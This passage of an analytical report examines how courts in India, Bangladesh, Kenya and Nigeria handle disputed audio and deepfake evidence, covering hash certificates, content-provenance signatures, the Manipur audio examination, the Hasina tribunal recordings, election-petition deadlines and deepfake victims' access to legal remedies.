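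The choice of hash function also matters. India's form accepts SHA-256 and two older functions, SHA-1 and MD5. LiveLaw's *How To Fulfill Requirements Of Admissibility Of Electronic Evidence* shows litigants how to compute an MD5 hash with free software. Researchers have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. A forger would have to prepare both files in advance, so this is a small risk for a clip on a seized phone, but free programs compute SHA-256 just as easily.

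The Supreme Court of India upheld the certificate requirement in *Pune Bar Association v. Union of India* on 22 May 2026. The judges compared a hash to an electronic fingerprint and said it helps ensure a record's "authenticity and integrity". A hash does protect integrity, but it supports authenticity only in the narrow sense that two copies are the same. The judges also cited deepfakes as one reason electronic evidence needs care, though a deepfake with a correct hash could meet the requirement they upheld.

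### What a signature could add

A hash taken by the police protects a recording only from the day of the seizure onward. A signature made by the recording device would protect it from the moment of capture, and in the example it would cover the missing eight days if the signed original survived. This is the best legal argument for Content Credentials, because the party with the recording would no longer have to account for everyone who had handled it.

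Some laws already favour signed records. Kenya's section 106G requires a court to presume that nobody has altered a securely signed record since it was signed, unless the other side proves otherwise. This would considerably help a petitioner who can't afford an expert. Nigeria's amendment recognises a digital signature as reliable if, among other things, it belongs to the signatory alone and any later change to the information is detectable.

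An election commission could benefit most from content provenance. If it signed every results form it published, a tribunal could quickly confirm that a form came from the commission and that nobody had changed it. The signature wouldn't show that officials had counted the votes correctly.

It is less clear whether a signature made by a witness's phone would qualify. Nigeria treats a signature as secure only if the signatory had exclusive control of the data used to create it, and the signatory seems to have to be a person. In C2PA, the signature belongs to the phone or the software. A publisher's separate identity assertion comes closer to what the law describes. No court in the four countries seems to have decided the matter. Ajileye says Nigeria's signature provisions are "tokenism" until the country has a wider law on electronic transactions.

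Judges might also trust a signature too much. Kenya's presumption applies to the whole record, but a C2PA signature may leave part of the file unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed Pixel photo, and a certified checking tool did not detect the change. If a judge applied the presumption to that photo, the other side would have to prove that the location was false, which few lawyers would know to try.

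Bangladesh has one safeguard against this kind of overconfidence. Its Speedy Trial Tribunal Act doesn't let a court convict someone on electronic recordings alone, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Khatun also stresses that the court makes the final decision on whether to admit evidence, and that the forensic report does not settle it.

### Finding someone to explain it

A watermark reading or detector score needs a witness who can answer questions about it. Indian law treats the grounds for an expert's opinion as relevant and lets the expert describe experiments. A fact-checker who uploaded a voice note to Google's site could testify that the site displayed "detected", but she couldn't explain how the decoder works or how close the file came to the threshold, and a lawyer for the other side would ask about both.

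Qualified examiners appear to be scarce. In the Pune case, the lawyers' association told the court that the government had authorised only a handful of bodies to examine electronic evidence. The Madras High Court had earlier held that only an authorised examiner could sign Part B of the certificate, and told the state to appoint more. The Supreme Court said this finding was not binding. It thought someone else with proven skill in computer forensics might be able to sign, but left the question open. This may widen the choice of experts, but it also gives opponents a new reason to challenge each one.

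Comparable figures on examiners, backlogs and fees are hard to find for any of the four countries. When Bangladesh's parliament passed its 2022 amendment, The Daily Star's *Evidence (Amendment) Bill, 2022 passed in parliament* reported an assurance that the country had enough laboratories, but gave no number. Individual cases give a better idea of how long an examination takes.

### Fifteen months in the Manipur case

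In August 2024, recordings leaked that seemed to implicate N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of the Indian state of Manipur, in ethnic violence that had killed more than 200 people. An organisation from the Kuki community, one of those involved in the violence, asked the Supreme Court to order an independent investigation. Truth Labs, a private laboratory, reported a 93% voice match with Singh. The state-run National Forensic Sciences University (NFSU) later found that the recordings had been edited and were unfit for voice comparison, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court*.

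The two findings could both be partly right, because someone can edit a genuine recording of a man's voice. A 93% match also doesn't mean a 93% chance that he said the words in that order. The examination went on for more than a year:

- **May 2025:** The court orders a new forensic report. In August the judges ask why it hasn't arrived and complain that "this can't go endlessly" (The Tribune's *NFSL says leaked audio clips alleging ex-Manipur CM's role tampered with*).
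- **October 2025:** NFSU reports breaks and signs of processing, and describes the clips as tampered with or possibly AI-generated. The Kuki group replies that the laboratory had received the wrong clips, and that it had misjudged even genuine samples of Singh's voice (Supreme Today).
- **December 2025:** The judges are "a little disturbed" that only selected clips went to the laboratory (The Tribune's *Manipur violence*).
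- **7 January 2026:** The court orders tests on all 48 minutes within six weeks, at the government's expense.
- **30 April 2026:** It again orders tests on the entire recording, preferably within six weeks (Yadav, in *Manipur violence*).
- **August 2026:** NFSU's latest report says that someone manipulated the recordings, and the court lets the Kuki group see it (Bakshi (2026), in *Biren Singh Audio Clips Manipulated, Says NFSU Analysis*).

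The government then asked the court to dismiss the case, but the judges first gave both sides a chance to respond to the forensic report, according to NDTV's *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated*. At that point, two years after the leak, the court had not ruled on whether the voice was Singh's.

The Supreme Court of India's January 2026 order in *Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust v. Union of India* is a good model for other courts because it separates two questions that a single verdict of "real" or "fake" would combine. The court asked the laboratory whether anyone had modified the audio, and then whether the voice matches admitted recordings of Singh.

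The allegation about the voice samples is so far only one party's claim, but it also deserves an answer. Any court could ask for the results on known genuine samples, as DUBAWA did when it compared the Tinubu voice notes with his real speeches.

Yadav reported that the parties argued over which files the laboratory had received, and that the judges asked whether the whistleblower would hand over the uncut recording. Much of the delay came from these questions rather than from forensic software. The uncut recording might do more to settle the matter than a fourth examination of the leaked clips.

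### Laboratory time and election deadlines

An Indian constitutional case can run for two years, but election petitions usually have to be decided faster. Kenya's constitution gives the Supreme Court 14 days from filing to decide a challenge to a presidential election, and Nigeria's gives election tribunals 180 days.

Some examinations are fast enough. On 13 January 2025, Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal ordered a police laboratory to examine recordings of the former prime minister Sheikh Hasina, according to The Daily Observer's *Voice records of Hasina, others on prosecution hands, ordered for forensic exam* (2025). The investigator who had seized the clips, quoted in DigiBangla Tech's *Audio Allegations*, said an inspector at the laboratory reported back on 16 January.

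| Examination time | Kenyan presidential petition (14 days) | Nigerian tribunal (180 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as in Bangladesh | In time | In time |
| 6 weeks, the target in the Manipur case | Four weeks late | In time |
| About 7 months, from the January order to the August hearing | Far too late | About a month late |

These cases aren't directly comparable. The seven months include the argument over files, and the police laboratory may have started before the formal order. Still, the six-week target came from a court that had asked the laboratory to hurry, and it is three times as long as a Kenyan presidential case is allowed to last.

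Petitioners in Nigeria have less time to obtain expert evidence than the 180 days suggest. They must file within 21 days of the declaration of the result. *Atiku v. INEC (No. 2)* (2023), the Nigerian Weekly Law Reports' report of the 2023 presidential case, lists a requirement to file a subpoenaed witness's sworn statement with the petition. A losing candidate therefore needs an expert within three weeks, before a tribunal can order any tests.

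In Kenya, judges hearing a presidential petition would also have to consider a disputed recording alongside the other issues in the case. The judgment on the 2022 presidential petition, published by Kenya Law (2022), covers the security and verifiability of the electoral technology as well as claims of irregularities and election offences. Judges have two weeks to decide all of this, so they are unlikely to wait for a laboratory to analyse a recording.

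Officials who act before the vote have even less time. A platform in India has three hours to remove unlawful content after a valid notice, so any official who wants to stop a clip on polling day has to decide without forensic help. An election commission could prepare by choosing its experts and collecting verified voice samples from the main candidates before the campaign begins.

### Judgments on alleged deepfakes

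Courts in these four countries seem to have rarely ruled on whether AI made a recording, and even more rarely in election cases. TechCabal's *Can Nigerian courts handle AI-generated evidence?*, published some time after January 2025, reported that Nigerian courts had not yet had a case about AI-generated evidence. The best-documented trials are in Bangladesh, where the recordings concerned the government's violent response to protests in July 2024.

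In August 2025, Hasina's state-appointed lawyer told the tribunal that AI had created the video of the killing of Abu Sayeed, a student protester. A witness denied the claim, according to The Daily Observer's *Hasina's lawyer claims Abu Sayeed killing video was AI-generated* (2025). A person who saw the shooting can contradict a claim like this without knowing anything about AI.

The prosecution used voice comparison for the phone calls. In another tribunal case, about Abu Sayeed's murder, a police forensic officer testified that the voices in one call matched those of Hasina and a former Dhaka mayor, Sheikh Fazle Noor Taposh. The Daily Star's *July uprising* reports that Hasina is heard saying she had ordered the use of lethal weapons. Investigators had also seized call records for three mobile numbers. Unlike a voice match, such records can show that two phones were connected at a certain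 time.

Earshot, a non-profit that investigates audio, also checked the leaked recording of the 18 July call with Taposh for the BBC. It found no sign of editing and concluded that AI almost certainly hadn't generated the recording, according to Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina personally approved use of lethal weapons in July*. The clip seems to be a recording of a call on speakerphone. DigiBangla Tech's *Verified Hasina Phone Clip to Strengthen Trial Transparency* reported that a prosecutor said he would submit the BBC's verification as evidence. Using outside verification was sensible because the police laboratory belonged to the state prosecuting Hasina.

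Opinio Juris' *Accountability as Instrument* (2026) argues that the tribunal nevertheless relied on the leaked recordings without examining them critically. The essay also disputes the tribunal's independence. The two complaints reinforce each other, because a technical finding is less persuasive when people distrust the court that weighs it.

Another call led to a dispute over what the speaker meant, which neither a forensic test nor a perfect signature on the call could settle. The tribunal convicted Hasina on 17 November 2025 and relied partly on her conversation with the vice-chancellor of Dhaka University. She spoke of having hanged "Razakars", a word for collaborators in the 1971 war, and said she would do the same to the students. The judges concluded that she had already ordered killings, but the words could also be a threat about the future. Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina trial* calls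 the judges' reading highly questionable, and its *Full ICT Tribunal judgment raises more questions about Hasina-Maksud conversation* pursues the objection after the full judgment appeared.

### Victims who never reach a judge

Many people with evidence of a deepfake don't get as far as a dispute about authenticity. Gamage and colleagues' 2025 workshops had 15 participants from Sri Lanka, 22 from India and 12 from Bangladesh. Lawyers took part in the Indian and Bangladeshi sessions.

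One Bangladeshi lawyer described several clients who had brought evidence of deepfake abuse and learned that no law covered it, so a better detector would not have helped them. A lawyer there also couldn't find anyone at the platforms to receive a removal request. Support groups run by feminist organisations offered victims legal referrals through encrypted channels, which participants considered safer than official reporting.

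India had more law, but participants called the provisions of its Information Technology Act slow and hard to use. One fact-checker sent forensic documentation of a synthetic election clip to a platform and got an automated reply that the evidence was insufficient. The Indian workshop took place in August 2025, six months before the new removal deadlines, so complaints may move faster now. Participants in all three countries saw official remedies as effectively out of victims' reach and ranked legal reform as the most urgent need.

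The study records what professionals think and have seen. It doesn't measure how often police investigate or courts convict, and its participants were mostly urban and well connected, so rural victims may have even fewer options. Many of the cases involved sexual images of women rather than forged political speeches, but the two categories overlap. Sri Lankan participants said that synthetic content about female candidates before elections had a silencing effect on those women, and a ruling months after the vote does little for a candidate who has stopped campaigning.
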